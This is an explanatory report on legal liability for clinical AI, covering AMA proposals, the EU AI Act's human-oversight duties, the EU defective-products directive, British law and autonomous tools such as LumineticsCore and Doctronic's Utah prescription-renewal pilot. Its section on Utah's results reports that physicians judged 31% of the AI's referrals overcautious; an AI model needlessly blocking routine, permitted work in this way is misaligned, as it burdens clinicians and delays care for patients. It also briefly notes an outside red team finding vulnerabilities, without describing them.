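The AMA mainly argues that the party able to prevent an injury should pay for it. Suppose a hospital's software makes 200,000 recommendations a year and a bug makes one in 10,000 of them dangerous. If doctors spent an extra minute checking each one, they would spend more than 3,300 hours a year looking for 20 errors, and would still miss some. They can't sustain that much checking, even if they are liable for the errors. Making the vendor liable gives it a reason to find the bug, which an engineer might then fix in a week.

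The principle that liability should follow control can also count against doctors. In Josh Sampson's case, the clinic chose a screening program meant for older people and had the ultrasound images that nobody interpreted. HeartWise controlled its advertising and its protocols. Under this principle, the clinic would probably have borne most of the liability, at least according to the family's expert evidence.

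Establishing who had control is a harder problem. Vendors write the contracts, and they can easily give the physician "final authority" over an output she has no means of checking. Courts would have to look at what she could see and how much time she had. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, recommends keeping records of which model version ran, what it produced and what uncertainty it displayed. Without such records, a patient may be unable to prove who could have prevented her injury.

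The AMA's proposal on required tools fits the principle well, because a doctor who must use a product can't avoid its faults by choosing another. It would matter more to independent doctors who use a hospital's systems but carry their own insurance than to doctors employed by the hospital, which generally pays for their negligence already.

### Whether protected doctors would check less

Doctors might check AI output less carefully if they couldn't be sued for relying on it. The earlier experiments on accountability only modestly support this worry, and doctors have other reasons to check, such as concern for the patient and the risk of losing their licence.

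Vendors could limit the proposed protection for using a product "as intended" by adding a sentence to their instructions, much as they now use disclaimers. If the instructions require the clinician to verify every output independently, a doctor who accepted one without checking didn't use the product as intended and might lose the protection. A legislature could prevent this by protecting doctors who made the checks that were realistic in the time available, but juries would then have to decide much the same question as they do under the current standard of care.

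Protecting doctors who decline AI advice is better justified, because the mock jurors' verdicts give doctors a reason to accept advice they doubt. But the AMA's wording, as reported, would also seem to protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without reading it, which could matter more as the tools improve. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, and Mello and Guha suggest that not adopting a tool could eventually count as harmful. If a program reliably found brain bleeds that radiologists missed, patients would be worse off under a law that let radiologists ignore it without consequence.

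A narrower law could protect doctors who looked at the software's warning, made their own assessment and briefly recorded why they disagreed. This would keep some pressure on doctors to consider good advice, but it would also add paperwork, which could become a formality if the software is often wrong.

### Prices and withdrawals

A developer facing more lawsuits might raise its prices or stop selling to hospitals. Suppose doctors use a tool a million times a year, and its faults seriously injure 20 patients, who receive an average of $500,000 each. If the developer had to pay, its costs would rise by $10 million a year, or $10 per use.

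But someone already pays for at least some of those injuries. If hospitals and their insurers now cover all 20, making the developer pay would raise the tool's price by about $10 per use and lower hospitals' other costs by a similar amount. Total costs would rise if more patients won compensation, or if insurers charged extra because they have little experience with such claims. Injured patients who currently receive nothing bear their losses themselves, though those losses don't appear in anyone's accounts.

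A higher price could be useful, since it would make a dangerous tool more expensive than a safe one. The risk of withdrawal is more serious for small developers, who might not be able to afford the insurance that the AMA wants to require, and for tools that prevent many injuries while causing a few. Leaving liability with hospitals has a similar effect on buyers, though. Mello and Guha warn that exaggerated fears of liability can make health care organisations too cautious about adopting AI.

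### A patient with no one to sue

Dividing responsibility among a developer, a doctor and a hospital can leave an injured patient with a weak claim against each. Suppose the developer has disclosed that its model gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases. The doctor uses the model as intended and follows a wrong recommendation that looked reasonable. Her hospital offers the model but doesn't require anyone to use it.

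Under the AMA's proposals, the doctor has protection. The hospital isn't responsible merely for requiring the tool, so the patient would need other evidence of negligence to sue it. The developer is liable only if the product was defective, and it will reply that a model with a disclosed error rate of 1% performed as described. The patient might then recover nothing, even though everyone agrees the advice injured her.

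Current law can produce the same result, because a doctor who acted reasonably isn't negligent. But the patient can still ask a jury whether the doctor should have caught the error. If a legislature removed the negligence claim against the doctor without making it easier to prove a defect, it would move part of the loss from doctors to patients, and developers would pay no more.

A legislature could avoid this by requiring the hospital to pay the patient first and letting it recover the developer's share under their contract. The hospital has the records, can usually pay and can investigate the software more easily than the patient can. This would work less well for a small clinic like the one in Albertville, which might have neither the money to pay a large award nor the bargaining power to get an indemnity from its vendor.

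## European rules on human oversight and defective software

American developers use licences and disclaimers to leave the final decision, and often the liability, with the doctor. Two European Union laws make this harder. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and a new directive lets injured patients claim compensation from a developer without proving that anyone was careless.

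### Building a system that people can oversee

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before it goes on sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as a program that looks for tumours on scans. The Act also lists as high-risk systems that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. An AI scribe that only drafts notes would often fall outside both groups.

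The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the rules on oversight as they stood in July 2026. The developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
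- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

A program that reads chest scans might therefore come with figures on the kinds of tumour it tends to miss, a way to hide its marks and an off switch. The developer can build such measures into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum time for checking a scan. An off switch is also of little use if the hospital no longer has enough staff to read the scans without the software.

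*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's drafting history doesn't explain why.

### The hospital's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital, as the deployer, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system and make sure that any input data the hospital controls suit the system's purpose. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the regulator. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

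These duties cover some of the problems in earlier sections. A hospital that let a laboratory's change of units corrupt its sepsis scores could breach the rule on input data. A hospital whose endoscopists could no longer find polyps unaided would struggle to show that its overseers were competent, although the Act doesn't explicitly require hospitals to measure that ability.

These duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

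### When software counts as a product

The new liability rules start earlier. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a hospital's own machines or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use or substantially modifies one it has bought. A patient making a claim must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires.

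Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. But they aren't liable if they supplied a safety update and the owner didn't install it. They can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

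The directive also addresses the patient's difficulty in finding out how the software works. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. He doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

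The new rules cover products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Many summaries say "after 9 December", the original wording, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved the date by a day. Software already on sale before then stays under the 1985 directive, so the new rules won't cover most of the AI that hospitals use today. A substantial update can bring an old program under the new rules, because the directive treats the result as a new product.

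### A missed lung tumour

Suppose a developer starts selling a program for reading lung scans in Germany in September 2028, after the AI Act's duties for medical devices have begun. The developer releases an update in January 2029. In March the program reports a 61-year-old man's scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. A year later he has incurable lung cancer, and the tumour is visible on the old scan.

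| Defendant | What the patient must show | Help with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The program was less safe than the public may expect, and this harmed him | EU rules on disclosure and presumptions |
| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital ran the program carelessly | National rules |
| Radiologist | A reasonable radiologist would have reported the tumour | National rules, and an expert can reread the scan |

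One missed tumour doesn't prove that the program was defective, since nobody is entitled to expect software to find every tumour. But if a product's very purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, the court must take its failure to do so into account. The patient's case would be much stronger if the developer had to disclose that the program missed 5% of tumours before the update and 20% after it. Those figures also give the chance that the update caused this particular miss:

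$$\frac{20\% - 5\%}{20\%} = 75\%.$$

He must then show that the miss caused his injury. Suppose doctors can cure 60% of such patients at the time of the first scan but only 20% a year later. Of every 80 patients whose cancer is incurable after the delay, 40 could not have been cured anyway, so the chance that the delay deprived him of a cure is 50%. Even if the radiologist would have reported any tumour that the program marked, the chance that the update deprived him of a cure is only 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. Many courts would reject a claim on those odds.

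The directive may help him here. If he proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury, provided that such defects typically cause that kind of injury. Software that misses tumours typically delays cancer treatment. He might still lose, because the developer could respond with the survival figures.

The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist missed the tumour too. The patient could claim his full loss from the developer, which might then recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A contract can shift that cost between the developer and the hospital, as in the United States, but it can't limit the patient's claim.

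The developer might argue instead that the program is safe as long as a radiologist checks the scan properly. But under the directive's preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. The preamble also treats some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes machinery users make when they lose concentration. Since the AI Act names automation bias, a developer could hardly claim that over-reliance on its program was unforeseeable.

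If the developer had breached Article 14 of the AI Act by hiding known weaknesses from the hospital, the court would have to presume that the program was defective, provided that article was meant to prevent this kind of injury. A patient harmed by a program that went on sale in 2027 couldn't use this argument, because the new liability rules would cover the program but Article 14 would not yet apply to it.

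His claim against the radiologist depends on what a reasonable radiologist would have seen. An expert who rereads the scan already knows there is a tumour, so a fairer test would mix the scan with others and give them all to several radiologists. The court would also have to decide whether to show those radiologists the program's wrong result. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, radiologists missed far more cancers when the supposed AI wrongly reported a normal image. Many competent radiologists might make the same mistake if they saw the wrong result, which could help the defence.

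The hospital is generally liable for its radiologist's negligence, and it may have been careless itself, for instance by ignoring staff who complained about the update. The AI Act gives the patient no right to compensation for a breach of Article 26, but he could use the breach as evidence of carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove claims based on fault. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). EU law therefore helps the patient prove his case against the developer, but he must rely on national law against the hospital and the radiologist.

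Some of the evidence may also be gone. He learned of his cancer a year after the scan, but the hospital only has to keep the program's logs for six months unless the program's purpose or another law calls for longer. The directive gives him three years to sue, starting when he knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Six months is too short for a cancer program. If the hospital still has the logs, German law may help him get them. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order third parties as well as the defendant to disclose evidence, though a third party's refusal doesn't lead to a presumption of defect.

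### Which countries are ready

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and at least four of the 27 had done so by early December 2026. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in the summer, and Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia in early November, but Lithuania's parliament had passed its act in June. Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament by the summer and may have passed them since.

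Other countries were clearly going to miss the deadline or come very close to missing it. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Ireland had published no draft law, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on the same day that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. People generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A patient in a late country could therefore have weaker rights than one in Germany, even if the same program injured both.

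The laws may also differ in content. Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants who have difficulty proving their case, even if the difficulty is not "excessive". This would favour patients, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows it.

In a survey published in November 2025, the World Health Organization's European office found that fewer than one in ten of the 50 countries that responded had liability standards for AI in health care. Patients in the other countries can still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, but neither they nor their doctors can easily predict the result.

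### The gap in British law

Neither EU law governs hospitals in Great Britain. Northern Ireland must implement the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland reported no significant progress there by September 2026. The main British law on defective products is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and Marks & Clerk note that software has been found not to be a "product" under it.

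In Britain, the man with the lung tumour would therefore probably sue the hospital or the radiologist. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers how an expert group's statement on English law applies to clinical negligence. If it was reasonable for the radiologist to rely on the program, her lawyers will argue that she wasn't negligent and so the claim fails. The patient would then have to sue the developer and either prove it was careless or persuade a court that the 1987 Act covers its software.

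Medical Protection's *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) warns that clinicians risk "absorbing all legal responsibility" when a patient is harmed, even if the AI system was defective. The organisation wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products. Pulse describes an example from the report in which a GP follows an AI system's unsafe advice to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient has a haemorrhage. Medical Protection accepts that the GP remains responsible for the prescription but argues that the developer should be liable too.

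An NHS doctor has less to lose financially than the warning suggests. Medical Protection itself says that taxpayers would ultimately pay for claims against the NHS, while private doctors rely on their own indemnity or insurance. If a doctor reasonably relied on the software, the patient may bear the loss instead.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, made a similar proposal on 8 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the commission's consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and its final report is due in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to legislate. Classifying AI as a product would give patients another party to sue, but it wouldn't stop them from suing the doctor. They would still have to prove that the AI was defective, which could be very difficult without the EU's rules on evidence.

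NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has been preparing guidance. The guidance could cover which records hospitals should keep, but it can't make developers liable.

### Can a law make doctors aware of their bias?

A developer could probably meet the duty on automation bias formally with a page in the manual and a short course, but there is little evidence that this would protect patients. Wrong advice still misled the doctors trained in AI in Qazi's first trial. A radiologist may know that people rely too much on software and still not know which of today's scans it has got wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

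Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". This standard is more useful because developers and regulators can test it. A developer could give radiologists old scans that include tumours the program missed, and measure how many of those tumours they find with and without the program. Regulators could require developers to publish the difference, or refuse to approve a program if the difference was too large.

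A developer would reasonably object that hospitals control the working conditions, including how many scans each radiologist reads. A program might pass the test with rested volunteers and fail on an understaffed night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier make the related criticism that the Act puts the duty of awareness mainly on developers, although the setting in which people work is also a cause of automation bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias itself, and recommend that technical standards draw on current research. It would probably be fairest for developers to test their programs before sale and for hospitals to repeat the test under their own working conditions.

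Until someone does that testing, the duty could make things worse for doctors. If a radiologist has signed a form saying that she understands automation bias, a patient's lawyer can use the form to make her mistake look more careless, even if the training did nothing to prevent it. Her hospital could make the record fairer by also noting how many scans she had to read that day.

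## Systems that act without a clinician

The European rules on oversight assume that someone can overrule the software. With an autonomous system, nobody checks the individual case before the result takes effect. LumineticsCore has worked this way in American clinics since 2018, determining whether people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, is meant to become autonomous in stages.

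### An eye test without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can often treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, before it affects sight, but many patients skip the regular examinations that would find it. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, moves the examination into the primary care clinic. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software prompts for new photographs if the first are too poor to read. It then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that she doesn't and should be tested again in 12 months.

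Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the main test of the software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and got four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a reading centre graded those images without seeing the software's results. The trial therefore tested the whole procedure, including the photography, against expert grading of better images than the software had.

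Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). After adjusting for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both figures exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the confidence interval for sensitivity (81.8% to 91.2%) extends below its target. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, also founded the company that makes the software.

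The FDA authorised the system in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It isn't intended for pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can progress quickly, or for anyone with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters. Patients who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye also need a different examination. The software doesn't check for other eye diseases, so a negative result doesn't rule out glaucoma.

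### What happens after the result

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's unadjusted rates, the software would detect 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 94 of the other 900 patients. The clinic would then have to arrange about 181 referrals based on results that none of its doctors produced, and slightly more than half would be false alarms.

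Some patients referred to an eye specialist won't go. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, while only 22% of those given an ordinary referral had their eyes examined within six months. But of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, only 16 (64%) went on to see an eye specialist.

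If the clinic's patients followed through at the same rate, 31 of the 87 correctly identified patients would never reach a specialist, more than twice as many as the software missed. Adults may behave differently from teenagers, and 25 people is a small sample, but the example shows how much the test's value depends on whether the clinic follows up with the patients it refers.

When autonomous AI does the screening, eye specialists see fewer healthy eyes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity* (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Bangladesh that randomly assigned 105 clinic days to work with or without the software. Completed visits by patients with diabetes rose from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist per hour. The trial did not measure strain, and specialists who no longer see the easy cases may find the day harder even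 if they get through more patients.

### Utah's waiver

Doctronic, a company based in New York, has an AI system that can renew prescriptions without a clinician. A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity, photographs her old prescription label and answers the system's questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The system also checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then approves 30, 60 or 90 more days of the drug or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

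The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's terms are set out in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which, despite its title, the parties had signed by 24 October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or under certain telehealth rules, for 12 months. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Tanner described the pilot as still running on 27 October 2026, so the state had presumably extended it.

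The division also promised not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as its "named prescriber". But the agreement does not change patients' legal remedies, so a patient could still try to sue the clinician named on her prescription, who may never have seen the request. Few arrangements come closer to a liability sink, although a court might well decide that the clinician had done nothing to be liable for.

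The system may renew about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, even though the same memo says a recent kidney test is relevant to it.

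Surescripts records don't reliably include kidney test results. In its memo, the office concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, but it recommends against requiring access to a full health record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them could benefit most from the pilot. Utah pharmacists can also already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office instead proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reasons when patients decline.

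Physicians review less as the pilot progresses:

- **Phase one.** For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two.** For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- **Phase three.** Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts of these stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The second difference matters more because a 10% sample would miss most phase-two mistakes, while under the agreement a physician would eventually see them all.

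### Objections from physicians and security testers

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it began, and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that the pilot was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. That is a fair answer about the risk at the time, but the board mainly objected to letting the AI authorise refills without a physician, which is planned for the later phases.

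Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example of what might be lost without a clinician. He told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's system does ask about side effects, but it can't detect a rash that the patient doesn't mention. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

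Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, is more sympathetic. She notes that renewals requested by email are unpaid work added to an already heavy administrative load, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. The state's memo adds that clinics often process renewals in queues, with little review of each patient. The fair comparison for the AI may therefore be a tired doctor clicking through a list, but nobody has published that comparison for the Utah pilot.

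Utah's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside "red team", which tries to make a system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. But such tests are concerned with atypical users, and some drugs on the list, such as the antidepressant nortriptyline, are dangerous in overdose even though they are not controlled. The identity check and the pharmacy record should make it hard for a patient to obtain a drug she has never had, but they wouldn't reveal that she was lying about her state of mind.

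### What the Utah results measure

In May 2026, Utah published five months of phase-one results from its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

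At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. Physicians would approve 655 of those and query 65, usually to get more information such as a laboratory result. The AI would refer the other 280 requests to a physician, and physicians would agree that 193 of them needed one.

When a physician questioned a renewal, a second one reviewed it. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the AI's decision appropriate. This method favors the AI, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might also have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, says that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison would be a better standard, but the slides don't give the figures.

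The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they had no way to notice. They had also seen its recommendation, which may have influenced them, as happened in the experiments with planted errors. A stronger test would have a second clinician interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's notes. The state has started an independent evaluation.

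The company and the state have made larger claims than these results can support.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The AI matches physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of cases | The company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% |
| Renewal by AI is safe | No serious incident reported in about three months, while physicians approved every renewal |
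| Patients will take their medicines more reliably and avoid hospital visits | Not yet measured |
| Clinicians will have less work | Not yet measured |

Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Even if none of the 250 phase-one patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval (roughly 3/*n* when there are no events among *n* patients). The state's office was more cautious than the company, writing that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

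### More exceptions for fewer doctors

If the May figures held in phase three, physicians would handle the 280 of every 1,000 requests that the AI refers and spot-check between 36 and 72 renewals. That is about a third as many cases as they see in phase one. Cases that really needed a physician would rise from 19% of their work to more than half. Physicians would also no longer see most of the routine cases that make an unusual one stand out.

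The spot checks would cover only three to seven of the 65 renewals that a physician would have queried, and the rest would go to the pharmacy. Pharmacists will know that an AI system approved the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic physician, so the pharmacist is the last person who can stop a mistake. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* asks how the pharmacist's legal responsibility applies when the decision came from AI. If a court decides that the pharmacist should have noticed the problem, part of the physician's liability will have moved to someone with even less information.

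Making the pilot safer also creates more work for clinicians. The state's memo proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or on clopidogrel, which also raises the risk of bleeding, answer questions about bleeding before every renewal. They would also see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. Patients on long-term prednisone would need a visit at 60 days and then every three months. These precautions are sensible, but someone has to book the appointments, order the tests and read the results. The memo also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

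Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious referrals. This would reduce physicians' work further, but the approval figures from phase one would no longer describe the system in use. The state would have to check whether the newly approved cases came from the 87 overcautious referrals or the 193 justified ones.

### Earning the right to act

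The AMA's framework of 13 October also covers how much authority to give an AI agent, which is software that carries out clinical tasks with some independence. Its central idea, as Kallur quotes it, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework sets out four questions, and the answers for the two systems differ a good deal.

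| Question | LumineticsCore | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| What clinical function does it perform? | Detects one disease in adults with diabetes | Renews about 190 drugs for many conditions |
| What shows that it can, and what happens if it fails? | A trial against a better examination. A miss usually delays treatment until the next test | Agreement with the company's own physicians. A wrong renewal could do harm within days |
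| What may it do, and under what conditions? | Give a result without review, for the patients the FDA specified | Renew listed drugs, with less physician review in each phase |
| Who is responsible? | The developer for the result, the clinic for most of the rest | Not settled |

By this standard, LumineticsCore qualifies for its narrow authority. Doctronic so far qualifies only to draft renewals for a physician to approve, though it may qualify for phase two once the independent evaluation is complete. The framework also calls for repeated reassessment, which would cover changes such as Doctronic's plan to approve more renewals.

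The AMA's criteria for the last question, such as authority and control, can conflict. Doctronic's named prescriber has formal authority over a renewal but doesn't control it or know about it, and the framework, as Kallur describes it, doesn't rank the criteria. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, had told Fortune (2026) in January that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". His position is hard to reconcile with dividing responsibility according to control when software makes the decision.

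Utah is considering a second scheme that would treat AI more like a new doctor. The state's slides include a three-step licence among their "long-term regulatory hypotheses". The steps are training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has also argued for a licensing framework.

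In this scheme's terms, LumineticsCore passed the FDA's examination but never had to serve a state-monitored residency. Doctronic is in something like a residency but hasn't taken the examination. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because an AI system could treat patients across the whole state at once, and a software update could change it overnight. A licence for AI would have to apply to a particular version and a particular list of tasks.

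### Whether developer liability fits

The case for making developers liable seems strongest when no clinician reviews the result. LumineticsCore's developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has publicly accepted liability and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) argue in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that the creator should assume liability for harm from the system's output when the clinic uses the system properly and as labelled.

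That condition excludes many cases. If a nurse tests a patient who already has floaters, or a doctor never sends the referral, the clinic would be responsible for the harm. The principle also wouldn't have covered the teenagers in the randomised trial, who were all below the authorised age of 22. The trial shows that the software misses about one case in eight, even when the clinic does everything right. A patient whose case it misses would still need to know whether the company accepts liability for every wrong result or only when the software performs worse than its published rate.

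| Step | LumineticsCore | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the input | The clinic takes the photographs, and the software rejects poor ones | The company designs the questions, but depends on the patient's answers and incomplete records |
| Choice of patients | The clinic, within the FDA's limits | The company, within the state's list |
| Follow-up | The clinic and the patient | Largely the company and its physicians |

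Control is therefore more concentrated at Doctronic than at Digital Diagnostics, and developer liability fits Doctronic better. But according to the state's memo, Doctronic said in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always have been $200.

Unlike a vendor that sells to hospitals, Doctronic deals with patients directly, so an injured patient may have personally agreed to its liability terms. A court might refuse to enforce them, but the patient would have to go to court to find out. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and not applying the damages limit to renewals, and its later slides list updated liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

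Doctronic had meanwhile announced malpractice insurance that, according to Becker, holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. An insurer generally pays what the insured company legally owes, so it would have had little to pay if the disclaimer had been legally effective. Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't decided whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

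Insurance can change a company's behaviour as well as pay for injuries, if the insurer charges more for a dangerous product or refuses to cover certain drugs. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 causes an injury that costs $500,000. The expected cost is $5 per renewal, which is more than the company charges. At one injury per million renewals, it is 50 cents. A premium that reflected this difference would give Doctronic a strong reason to be careful. But after 10,000 renewals the insurer would probably have seen no injuries at either rate, so it couldn't tell which premium was right. In the early years, the premium would have to depend on things the insurer can inspect, such as the list of drugs and the rules for referral. Without those conditions, insurance would mostly protect the company from the cost of its own mistakes, though it would also ensure there was money to pay the patient.

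### More pilots, and agents in hospitals

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Utah had dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list but had gone further with an app from Nolla Health, which chooses new acne treatments from eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches, then checks at least 10% a month. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name. Nolla met with the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

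The state has also approved a second renewal service, August AI, and a program from Expect Fitness that plans pelvic-floor exercises, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Its slides mention about 40 further proposals. Mello had warned of such "scope creep", in which approval of one modest use quickly leads to many others. Letting AI write new prescriptions for an acne cream is a low-risk way to start, but Utah approved this larger role before anyone had published patient outcomes from AI renewals.

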